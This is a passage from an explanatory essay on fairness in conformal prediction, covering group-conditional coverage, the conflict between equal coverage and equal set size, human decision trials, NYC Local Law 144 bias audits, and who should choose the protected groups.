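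| Order of accumulated error | Size | Possible coverage gap in the group |
|---|---|---|
| √T_g | 32 misses | 3 points |
| √T | 316 misses | 32 points |

Under the √T bound, a group with a 90% target could have only 58% coverage, even before constants are included. Reducing that gap to 2 points would take 25 million rounds under this bound. Under the √T_g bound, it would take 250,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Disjoint groups avoid the problem because adaptive conformal inference can run separately in each one and keep its accumulated error below a fixed number.

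### Computing time and a comparison of the families

Separate calibration takes one sort per group, after which each new prediction is almost instant. Quantile regression solves one optimization problem, and the developer can reuse the fitted threshold for everyone. The method of Gibbs and colleagues solves an optimization problem with about n + d variables for each new case. If that took one second, 100,000 predictions would take about 28 hours on a single processor. A one-second delay could be acceptable in a clinic, but not in a service that answers thousands of requests a second.

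Even a single threshold may be hard to compute when the family is infinite. Barber and colleagues leave open how to efficiently find the largest threshold over all balls that contain a given patient. In multicalibration, the hard step is finding violated groups. The basic method of Lu and colleagues tracks one objective for every group and every pattern of signs over the grid of predictions. Two linked quantities with 20 levels each give 2⁸⁰⁰ patterns. Lu and colleagues show how to handle all these objectives in polynomial time without listing them, but only under further conditions.

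The next table compares the main options at a 90% target. The sample sizes for fitted functions, threshold levels and sequences omit unknown constants.

| Kind of family | Guarantee | Data needed | Effect on set size | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint named groups, separate calibration | Target in each group, averaged over calibration sets | 9 cases per group for a finite threshold; 900 for a standard deviation of 1 point | Larger for hard groups, smaller for easy ones; 2% larger with 99 cases per irrelevant group in the example | One sort per group |
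| Finite list of overlapping groups or functions, refitted for each case | Target in each group, averaged over calibration sets; exact if randomized | 10,000 cases for an excess of at most 2 points, with ten groups and a 5% group | Tends to grow with each irrelevant function | One optimization per new case |
| The same list, fitted once | Approximate, for the calibration set in hand, with error of order √(d/n) | At least 10 to 20 cases per adjustable number | Too small without a correction | One optimization in total |
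| Every group above a minimum size in a rich class, largest threshold | At least the target in each group, averaged over calibration sets | VC dimension well below δn/ln²n | Too large for easy cases; no better than protecting all groups once the dimension reaches 2n + 2 | Possibly infeasible |
| Groups combined with threshold levels | Multivalid coverage up to an error of ε | Order ε⁻³ | Follows the needs of each level, apart from rounding | Repeated search for violated groups |
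| One attribute selected from the data for each case | Target for the selected attribute, averaged over calibration sets | A few hundred cases in simulations | Slightly larger than with one threshold | About n calibrations per candidate answer |
| Overlapping groups in an adversarial sequence | Accumulated error of order √T or about √T_g | 25 million or 250,000 rounds for a 2-point gap in a 1% group | Depends on the sequence | One update per group in each round |

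## Whether equal coverage helps the people in the groups

A hospital that collects extra data for a richer family of groups, or accepts larger prediction sets, presumably wants to benefit the patients in those groups. A prediction set usually affects patients through someone else's decision. For example, a doctor reads a list of possible diagnoses, then picks one, orders a test or sends the patient home. Coverage measures only whether the list contains the right diagnosis, and the doctor can still choose the wrong one when it does.

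### Experiments with human decision-makers

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials with 600 people recruited online, 200 for each of three tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | Identify a person's occupation from a photograph, visible for one second (20 options) | Apparent age: younger, middle, older, unknown |
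| BiosBias | Identify a person's occupation from a short biography (10 options) | Female, male |
| RAVDESS | Identify the emotion in an actor's voice (8 options) | Female, male |

The groups are the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings. The participants who classified them correspond to the doctor.

For each task, 50 participants worked without help as controls. Another 150, split evenly between three conditions, saw prediction sets from the same model with a 90% coverage target. The first condition used marginal sets, which have a single conformal threshold. The second used group-conditional sets, which have a separate threshold for each group. The third used sets from a method that fixes the average set size over all cases but doesn't make it equal between groups. After 20 practice items, each participant classified 50 more, for a total of 30,000 responses across all tasks.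 Participants could choose an answer outside the set, earned a penny for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after every item.

Disparate impact here means that the sets improved accuracy more for some groups than for others. On FACET, the largest difference between two groups' gains was 1.8 percentage points with fixed-average sets, 3.2 with marginal sets and 6.3 with group-conditional sets.

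The main analysis expresses each group's gain as an odds ratio, adjusted for item difficulty and for repeated answers by the same person. If participants are right 60% of the time without help, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise their accuracy to 67%, and one of 0.91 would lower it to 58%. The inequality ratio in the next table is the highest group odds ratio divided by the lowest, so it is 1 when all groups gain equally.

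| Dataset | Sets | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average set size | Inequality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Fixed average | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| FACET | Marginal | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| FACET | Group-conditional | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| BiosBias | Fixed average | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| BiosBias | Marginal | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
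| BiosBias | Group-conditional | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| RAVDESS | Fixed average | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| RAVDESS | Marginal | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| RAVDESS | Group-conditional | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Group-conditional sets had the smallest coverage gap on every dataset, but their gains were always less equal across groups than those from marginal sets. Their gains were the least equal of all on FACET and RAVDESS, and about as unequal as those from fixed-average sets on BiosBias. On RAVDESS, marginal sets helped almost equally with female and male voices (odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.36), while group-conditional sets helped more with female voices (1.43 and 1.12).

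On FACET, the odds ratio with group-conditional sets was 1.37 for younger people and 0.91 for older ones. The sets may have made participants slightly worse at classifying older people, but the 0.91 is not statistically significant. Older people appeared in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each arm of the trial probably had about 160 responses for them. The inequality ratio is only descriptive, and the best evidence is that the results on all three datasets go in the same direction.

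The equality of gains also doesn't fully measure benefit, because sets that helped nobody would have a perfect ratio of 1. On BiosBias, switching from marginal to group-conditional sets raised the odds ratio for women from 1.46 to 1.91 and lowered it for men from 1.63 to 1.44. The gains became less equal, but the total number of correct answers may well have risen.

### Set size as the explanation

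Cresswell and colleagues predicted this result before the trials. When a model is less accurate on one group, equalizing coverage adds labels to that group's sets and removes them from the other group's. People choose more accurately from small sets, especially sets with one label, so they improve most on the group for which the model was already more accurate.

Across the nine combinations of dataset and method, gains were less equal when set sizes differed more between the most- and least-helped groups. Differences in coverage showed no such pattern. Set size can't be the whole explanation, because fixed-average sets on BiosBias were almost the same size for women and men and still produced a ratio of 1.34. The researchers recommend equalizing set size between groups, but no arm of their trials did so deliberately.

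Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Procedure*, using language models such as GPT-4o-mini in place of the human participants. Group-conditional sets again led to less equal gains than marginal sets on all three datasets. On RAVDESS, group-conditional sets helped one group 79% more than the other, compared with 28% in the human trial. On BiosBias, the difference was 8.1%, only slightly above the 6.9% for marginal sets.

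They also compared five calibration methods on these datasets and a fourth, about incomes. On each dataset, gains tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes, and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. This support is limited because each trend rests on five data points, and it is not an independent replication because two of the researchers had also worked on the human trials.

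### The conflict between equal coverage and equal set size

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* why a developer usually can't have both. They start with a single threshold for everyone. If overall coverage is exactly on target, any excess coverage in some groups must balance shortfalls in others when each group is weighted by its share of cases.

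The size of these gaps depends on how far apart the groups' own thresholds are. Suppose two equally large groups would need thresholds of 12 and 22 mmHg for 90% coverage, and at least 1% of each group's errors fall within every 1 mmHg between those values. The shared threshold lies somewhere between 12 and 22, so it is at least 5 mmHg from one group's own threshold. Coverage in that group is therefore off by at least 5 percentage points. The two gaps must balance, so one group has at least 95% coverage and the other at most 85%. The general bound is

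standard deviation of coverage across groups ≥ m × standard deviation of the groups' own thresholds,

where m reflects how densely the scores lie between the shared threshold and each group's own. Collecting more calibration data does not remove this gap, because it comes from the population and not from sampling error.

Separate thresholds remove the coverage gap but make the sets unequal in size. Suppose a model ranks the possible diagnoses for each patient, and the prediction set is the top of that ranking. Half the patients are easy to diagnose and half are hard.

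| Diagnoses on the list | Coverage, easy patients | Coverage, hard patients | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 65% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 94.75% |

With separate thresholds, easy patients get one diagnosis and hard patients get five, and both groups have 90% coverage. The average list has three diagnoses. If the hospital gives everyone three instead, coverage is 98% for easy patients and 75% for hard ones, and overall coverage falls below 90%. The hospital would have to give everyone four diagnoses to meet the overall target with equal lists, and hard patients would still have only 83% coverage.

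Gao and colleagues prove that equal coverage makes set sizes unequal whenever the group that needs a higher threshold would already have larger sets under a shared threshold. Conversely, if sizes differ when coverage is equal, moving both groups to a common size in between raises coverage in one and lowers it in the other. Equal coverage and equal size are compatible when the two groups have the same distributions of scores and set sizes. They are also compatible when every set lists all possible diagnoses, but such sets are useless despite covering everyone.

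The conflict matters more on some datasets than on others. When the task was to predict occupations from biographies, a single threshold left coverage only about 0.2 percentage points above target for men and 0.1 below it for women. Separate thresholds gave average set sizes of 1.01 for men and 1.02 for women. The effects were larger on the FACET dataset.

| Age group | Coverage, one threshold | Average set size, one threshold | Average set size, separate thresholds | Coverage change from separate thresholds to equal sizes |
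|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 91.8% | 1.96 | 1.88 | +0.5 points |
| Middle | 89.7% | 2.07 | 2.09 | +0.3 points |
| Older | 89.0% | 2.33 | 1.99 | +2.6 points |
| Unknown | 89.8% | 2.38 | 2.71 | −4.2 points |

Separate thresholds doubled the largest size gap, from 0.41 to 0.83 labels. They also gave older people smaller sets, although coverage for them was already slightly below 90% on the test data. Only about 540 older people were in the calibration data and 190 in the test data, so this is probably a chance difference between the two samples.

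The later study's size gap of 0.83 labels is far below the 3.16 in the human trial, though both used the same dataset and underlying model. The later study had more calibration data and different settings for the score, so some of the inequality in the trial may have come from its smaller calibration set and its score settings rather than from equal coverage.

Comparing average set sizes between social groups can be misleading. Suppose women's sets average 2.1 labels in easy occupations and 5.1 in hard ones, while men's average 2 and 5. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are in easy occupations, the overall averages are 2.7 for women and 4.4 for men, so women appear better off even though their sets are larger in both kinds of occupation.

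Averages can hide coverage gaps in the same way. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrated separately for women and men on biographies, but coverage within one occupation still differed by 16.1 percentage points between the two. They then used separate data to adjust the scores by sex and occupation before calibrating by sex. This reduced the worst gap to 9.0 points and kept the coverage guarantee for each sex, while the average prediction set grew by only 0.01 labels.

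### What coverage is for

Romano and colleagues proposed equalized coverage as a way to communicate uncertainty to decision-makers without bias. From this point of view, the long list for a hard patient is useful because it shows the doctor how uncertain the prediction is. A list of three, though it looks more helpful, would mislead a doctor who believes it is 90% reliable, because it misses the right diagnosis for a quarter of hard patients.

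How much harm this does depends on what the doctor does about diagnoses not on the list. If the doctor stops investigating them, every miss is an overlooked illness. Among 1,000 hard patients, that would mean 250 overlooked illnesses with lists of three and 100 with lists of five. The human trials provide little evidence about this kind of use, because participants could ignore the set, a miss cost them at most a penny, and immediate feedback helped them learn how far to trust the sets. If they had been required to choose from the set, their accuracy could not have exceeded its coverage.

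This is a good argument for high coverage where misses are harmful, but it does not show that coverage should be equal. Suppose the doctor orders one test for each diagnosis on the list. Adding a diagnosis is worthwhile if the increase in coverage times the cost of a miss is greater than the cost of a test. The next table applies this rule to the example, assuming a sixth diagnosis would add only 3 percentage points of coverage for hard patients.

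| Cost of a miss | Best list, easy patients | Best list, hard patients | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tests | 1 diagnosis | 4 diagnoses | 90% and 83% |
| 15 tests | 1 diagnosis | 5 diagnoses | 90% and 90% |
| 20 tests | 2 diagnoses | 5 diagnoses | 96% and 90% |

Equal coverage gives the best lists only when a miss is about 15 times as bad as a test, and equal list sizes are not best in any row. The stronger reason for equal coverage is honesty. If a hospital tells every patient that its lists are 90% reliable, that should be as true for hard patients as for easy ones. The hospital could also be honest by giving everyone three diagnoses and disclosing that coverage is 98% for one group and 75% for the other, as long as doctors would act on the difference.

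### Choosing groups by how people will use the sets

The case against equalized coverage is strongest when a person treats the set as a suggestion and makes the final choice, as in sorting photographs or biographies. Small, informative sets matter most here, and it makes sense to group cases by difficulty. Liu and colleagues recommend clustering labels that are about equally hard to predict and giving each cluster its own threshold, which applies to everyone regardless of sex or race. In their tests on BiosBias and RAVDESS, the difference in set size between women and men was smallest with two clusters and grew again with many more. The developer should still check accuracy by social group, with and without the sets, because a method that ignores race or sex can help some groups more than others.

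Coverage matters more when the prediction set rules out possibilities or triggers an action that nobody reviews. The groups should then reflect how much harm a miss does. A hospital could set a stricter coverage target for cancers than for minor infections, or for patients it sends home than for those it keeps under observation. Age and sex would be poor substitutes unless they predicted which misses do the most harm.

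Social attributes belong in the family when the operator makes a promise to the people they describe, or when there is reason to suspect that the model serves those people badly. If a patients' association asks whether the 90% figure holds for disabled patients, it needs a guarantee for that group, and a guarantee for difficult cases is not enough. Equal coverage would mean the figure is reliable for disabled patients, but the association would also need to ask whether they get better diagnoses because of the system.

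One system may have several of these uses. A triage nurse might use a list of diagnoses to decide whom to send home, while a specialist uses the same list as a reminder of what to consider. The hospital could calibrate two versions, one with a strict coverage target on dangerous diagnoses for the nurse and one with shorter lists for the specialist, as long as it reports the coverage of each.

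## Who should have the authority to choose the groups

When the hospital calibrates one version of its list for the triage nurse and another for the specialist, it decides whose misses matter most. The mathematics doesn't establish that the hospital has the right to make that decision. A legislature, the patients, or an outside auditor could make it instead. Any of them could choose badly because they know too little about the data or the patients, want a flattering result, are accountable to nobody, or name groups that the calibration data can't support.

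### The developer

The main argument for letting the developer choose is that the developer knows more about the data and the model. The hospital's statisticians know that they have 300 calibration cases with kidney disease and eight with a rare blood disorder. An outsider who insisted on separate calibration for those eight would get prediction sets containing every possible diagnosis. The developer also sees the model's errors first and can work out how much each extra group would enlarge the sets.

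But the developer can use the same knowledge to predict which groups will look good. Coarse groups are the safest choice for a developer who wants good results, because surplus coverage in one part of a large group can hide misses in another.

Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, found such a case in German employment records. They built 900 versions of a model that predicted whether a job seeker would stay unemployed for more than a year. The versions differed in six design decisions: the number of training cases, the years these came from, whether to withhold attributes such as sex or nationality from the model, whether to leave non-Germans out of the training data, whether to rescale the inputs, and which of five kinds of model to use. The researchers set a single conformal threshold for each version, with a 90% target, using 86,692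 cases from 2015. They then measured coverage on 89,710 cases from 2016.

| Group | Median coverage across the 900 versions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-Germans | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

An employment office that reported coverage for women and for non-Germans would typically show 91% for both, but median coverage was 88.6% for non-German women and 92.7% for non-German men. This is a mild example of the checkerboard pattern, which can be missed when coverage is reported by one attribute at a time.

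The choice of model mattered too. Random forests and gradient boosting gave smaller prediction sets than the linear models, but lower coverage for non-German women. A developer who preferred small sets would therefore tend to pick a model that served this group worse, without meaning to. Someone who wanted to hide a gap could search the 900 versions for one with convenient figures. The kind of model explained 31% of the variation in average set size, while withholding protected attributes from the model, which sounds like the decision most relevant to fairness, explained less than 1% on its own.

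This is a single case study. The typical shortfall for non-German women was only 1.4 percentage points, and some of it may reflect changes between 2015 and 2016. But all 900 versions used one threshold for everyone. If the office had calibrated separately for non-German women, their coverage would have been close to 90% with any of the models, apart from changes between the two years, and the choice of model would have affected mainly the size of their prediction sets. An outside body can therefore remove much of this discretion by specifying the groups, without telling the developer how to build the model.

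### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature can demand results for groups that a developer would rather not examine, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. New York City took a similar approach to hiring software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

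The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the groups for audits under Local Law 144. An auditor must report separately on sex, on race or ethnicity, and on every combination of the two, using categories that employers already report to the federal government. For each category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of applicants the tool selects divided by the share selected in the most-selected category. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

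These rules do not require coverage, because a selection rate measures how often a tool picks people, regardless of whether its predictions are right. A tool that picked applicants at random would have nearly equal impact ratios in large groups. The law is useful here as an example of a public body writing the list of groups.

The list changed as the department drafted the rules. The second draft, from December 2022, made clear that auditors must report on intersections. The final version allowed auditors to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate.

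A worked example in the rules shows how much this exception can matter. It has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, so the auditor may exclude any category with 51 people or fewer. The lowest impact ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. Excluding the three categories below the limit raises the lowest ratio to 0.806, which is above 0.8. But if the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90, so an auditor could reasonably call the figure too noisy to use.

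A percentage is a poor test of noise, though. Another example in the rules has only 168 applicants, and the auditor must calculate a ratio for a category of four people because four is 2.4% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,999. If a coverage law copied the 2% limit, it would exempt groups whose coverage an auditor could measure with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. A minimum number of cases would make more sense.

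In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. The audits often left out the ratios for Indigenous applicants under the 2% exception. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and for the smallest groups even a few missing records meant that the true ratio could have been almost anything. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants and filled in the scores with a random number generator. Nearly all the audits reported only on the categories the law required.

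The choice of categories was also political. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the rule-making process that links the lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age to industry lobbying. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. When Gerchick and colleagues published in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action by the city. The law had produced a public list of groups, but employers faced little pressure to act on the audit results.

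### The people affected

Patients may know about failures that no database records. For example, those who speak through an interpreter might notice that staff shorten their answers in the chart. If the hospital doesn't record who used an interpreter, neither the developer nor an auditor can form that group, however rich the function class. The most useful power for patients may therefore be the right to have an attribute recorded, since this must happen before anyone can decide to guarantee coverage for groups defined by it.

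People must also be willing to disclose the attribute. The gaps in New York's audits suggest that missing records can quickly make figures for small groups unreliable. A patients' association may be better able than the hospital to explain to its members why the question is worth answering.

Patients suffer the consequences of misses, so they have good reason to look for them. They have less reason to consider that protecting their own group leaves everyone else with less data and larger prediction sets, and they usually can't tell whether the calibration data would support that protection. It is also unclear who speaks for patients. A diabetes association answers to its members, and people with a rare or stigmatized condition may have no association.

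Public consultation lets people comment but gives them no control over the outcome. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two public hearings and lists employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organizations among the commenters. The list does not include job applicants, so the advocacy organizations presumably spoke for most of them.

### Independent auditors

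An auditor with no stake in a good result can look for failures that a developer would rather not find, and can do so after seeing how the system behaves. New York's rules are meant to ensure this independence by excluding anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either.

These conditions have a weakness, because an auditor who hopes for more work from vendors has a stake in a good result. In the example in the rules, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor supplies the data to the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor who declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

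An auditor who builds a reputation by exposing failures has the opposite incentive and could search many small groups and publish the worst results without correcting for chance.

Tiny groups cause a different problem if the auditor's choices bind the developer. With enough of them, Gibbs and colleagues' upper bound on coverage no longer rules out prediction sets that contain every possible answer. Larger sets for one group's benefit can also burden patients outside it, and patients cannot remove an auditor who chooses the groups badly.

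### One patient in several groups

Whoever chooses the groups, a patient will usually belong to more than one. Suppose a 70-year-old with kidney disease asks how reliable her prediction set is. If the miss rate is 10% for all patients, 14% for the over-65s and 25% for people with kidney disease, the hospital could truthfully quote her any of the three.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this difficulty the problem of the reference class. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, he proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. That rules out the figure for all patients, but the other two groups overlap and neither contains the other. The group of over-65s with kidney disease is narrower but may have too few cases, and somebody has to decide how many are enough.

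Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's view that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. Even if one class is the right one, people may have no way of finding out which. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as something people construct, and argues that on this view the choice of class is not really a problem. That may remove the need to search for a patient's one true probability, but the hospital still has to decide what to tell her.

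*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) offers a practical way to narrow such disputes. Its method applies to predicted probabilities of any yes-or-no outcome. Once a system is fixed, whether its prediction set misses the true answer is such an outcome, so two parties who disagree about coverage could use the method.

1. The parties find all the cases where their predictions differ by more than a tolerance ε. If there are few enough of these, they stop.
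2. They separate the disputed cases in which the first party's prediction is higher from those in which the second party's is higher.
3. In each of these two sets, they compare each party's average prediction with the rate at which the outcome actually occurred.
4. A party whose average is wrong shifts its predictions for that set by the size of the error. The parties then return to step 1.

At least one party must turn out to be wrong. If the disputed cases are a share p of all cases, one of the two sets contains at least p/2. The parties' average predictions on that set differ by more than ε, so the actual rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. The set's share of cases times the squared error is therefore at least

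p/2 × (ε/2)² = pε²/8.

Each correction reduces that party's average squared error by at least this amount, so the corrections must end, as they do in the patching algorithm.

Suppose the hospital predicts misses from age and a patients' association predicts them from kidney disease. Each is right on average for its own groups. They use a tolerance of 5 percentage points, weight each squared error by the share of patients it affects, and always correct the largest first.

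| Patients | Share | Actual miss rate | Hospital, before and after | Association, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, kidney disease | 10% | 30% | 14% → 28% | 25% → 25% |
| Over 65, no kidney disease | 40% | 10% | 14% → 10% | 7% → 7% |
| Younger, kidney disease | 5% | 15% | 6% → 20% | 25% → 15% |
| Younger, no kidney disease | 45% | 5% | 6% → 6% | 7% → 7% |

At the start, the parties disagree about 55% of patients. The association's predictions are higher for everyone with kidney disease, and the hospital's are too low compared with the actual rate in that group. Once these are corrected, the hospital lowers its prediction for over-65s without kidney disease, and the association lowers its own for younger patients with kidney disease. The two models then agree to within 5 points on everyone.

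Roth and colleagues prove that the number of cases the procedure needs doesn't depend on how complicated the two models are. To leave at most 1% of people in dispute, the parties don't need much more data than they would to estimate a single average in a group that makes up 1% of the population.

But it guarantees only that the models agree, not that they are right. The two models now estimate the 70-year-old's miss rate at 28% and 25%, while the actual rate among patients like her is 30%. Roth and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. If people record only the date, data on past rain can't show whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or God had picked the rainy days at random in advance.

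The models may also still disagree about a few people at the end. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who has no reason to care that the models agree about everybody else. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person, which is feasible because there are few of them. For coverage, the hospital could give these patients the larger of the two prediction sets.

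The procedure also requires both parties to accept the same data. If the association objects that the records leave out patients who never came back, the two sides have no agreed data to test their predictions on. An objection that the records lack an important attribute is easier to answer. Roth and colleagues reply that the parties can add it, since recording more about each person doesn't increase the number of cases they need.

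Reconciliation can't settle what to do about the miss rates once everyone accepts them. The hospital and the association may agree that the prediction sets miss far too often for older patients with kidney disease. If there is only enough data to protect one group, they may still disagree about whether to protect these patients or another group of the same size with the same miss rate. That disagreement is about whose harm matters more and who should have to accept larger sets.

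### Dividing the authority

One way to use the strengths of all four parties is to give each of them part of the choice.

The legislature would set a minimum list of named groups, after hearing from the people in them. New York's experience suggests that a list alone achieves little, so a coverage law would also need to state the target, how far coverage may fall below it, how many cases a group needs before the rule applies, and what happens to a developer who fails to comply. It should also give people a way to have new attributes recorded.

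The developer would choose the rest of the function class and publish a plain description of it, including the features it uses and the estimated coverage for different kinds of patient. The regulator could also ask for coverage under several plausible models, as Broden and colleagues calculated it, so that outsiders can see whether the chosen model is unusually bad for some group.

Auditors would then have a limited number of places for groups or events that they discover, such as "sent home with only minor diagnoses on the list". An event that depends on the prediction would need one of the online methods designed for such events. For groups defined by the input, the bound of Gibbs and colleagues gives a way to set the limit. If coverage may exceed the target by at most a margin m in a group with share P(G), the total number of groups can be as high as

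m × (n + 1) × P(G).

With 10,000 calibration cases, a smallest group of 5% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the bound allows 20 groups. If the law names nine and the developer adds five, six remain for auditors to choose. Another 5,000 calibration cases would allow ten more groups. The limit is cautious because the bound applies only to the unrandomized version of the method.

A limit forces auditors to decide which failures matter most and stops them from adding too many tiny groups. To claim a place for a group, an auditor would have to confirm the failure on fresh data, and the hospital would then recalibrate on cases not used to find it. The law should reserve these places for auditors, because a developer could otherwise fill them with easy groups first. It would also help if the regulator assigned auditors to developers, so that no auditor depended on a developer for the next contract.

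Some groups will be too small to put on the list. The remedy Roth and colleagues propose for Kasey suits the patients in these groups better than a statistical guarantee does. The hospital could have a doctor review each of their cases, though it can afford this only while such patients are few.

Two groups will sometimes compete for the last place in the family. Fresh data can show whether each group's coverage is too low, but if it is too low for both, somebody has to choose between them. The developer would be tempted to pick the cheaper group, and the auditor the one that would attract more publicity. It is better to leave the decision to a regulator who has to give reasons in public, provided that both groups can present their case and appeal against the result.
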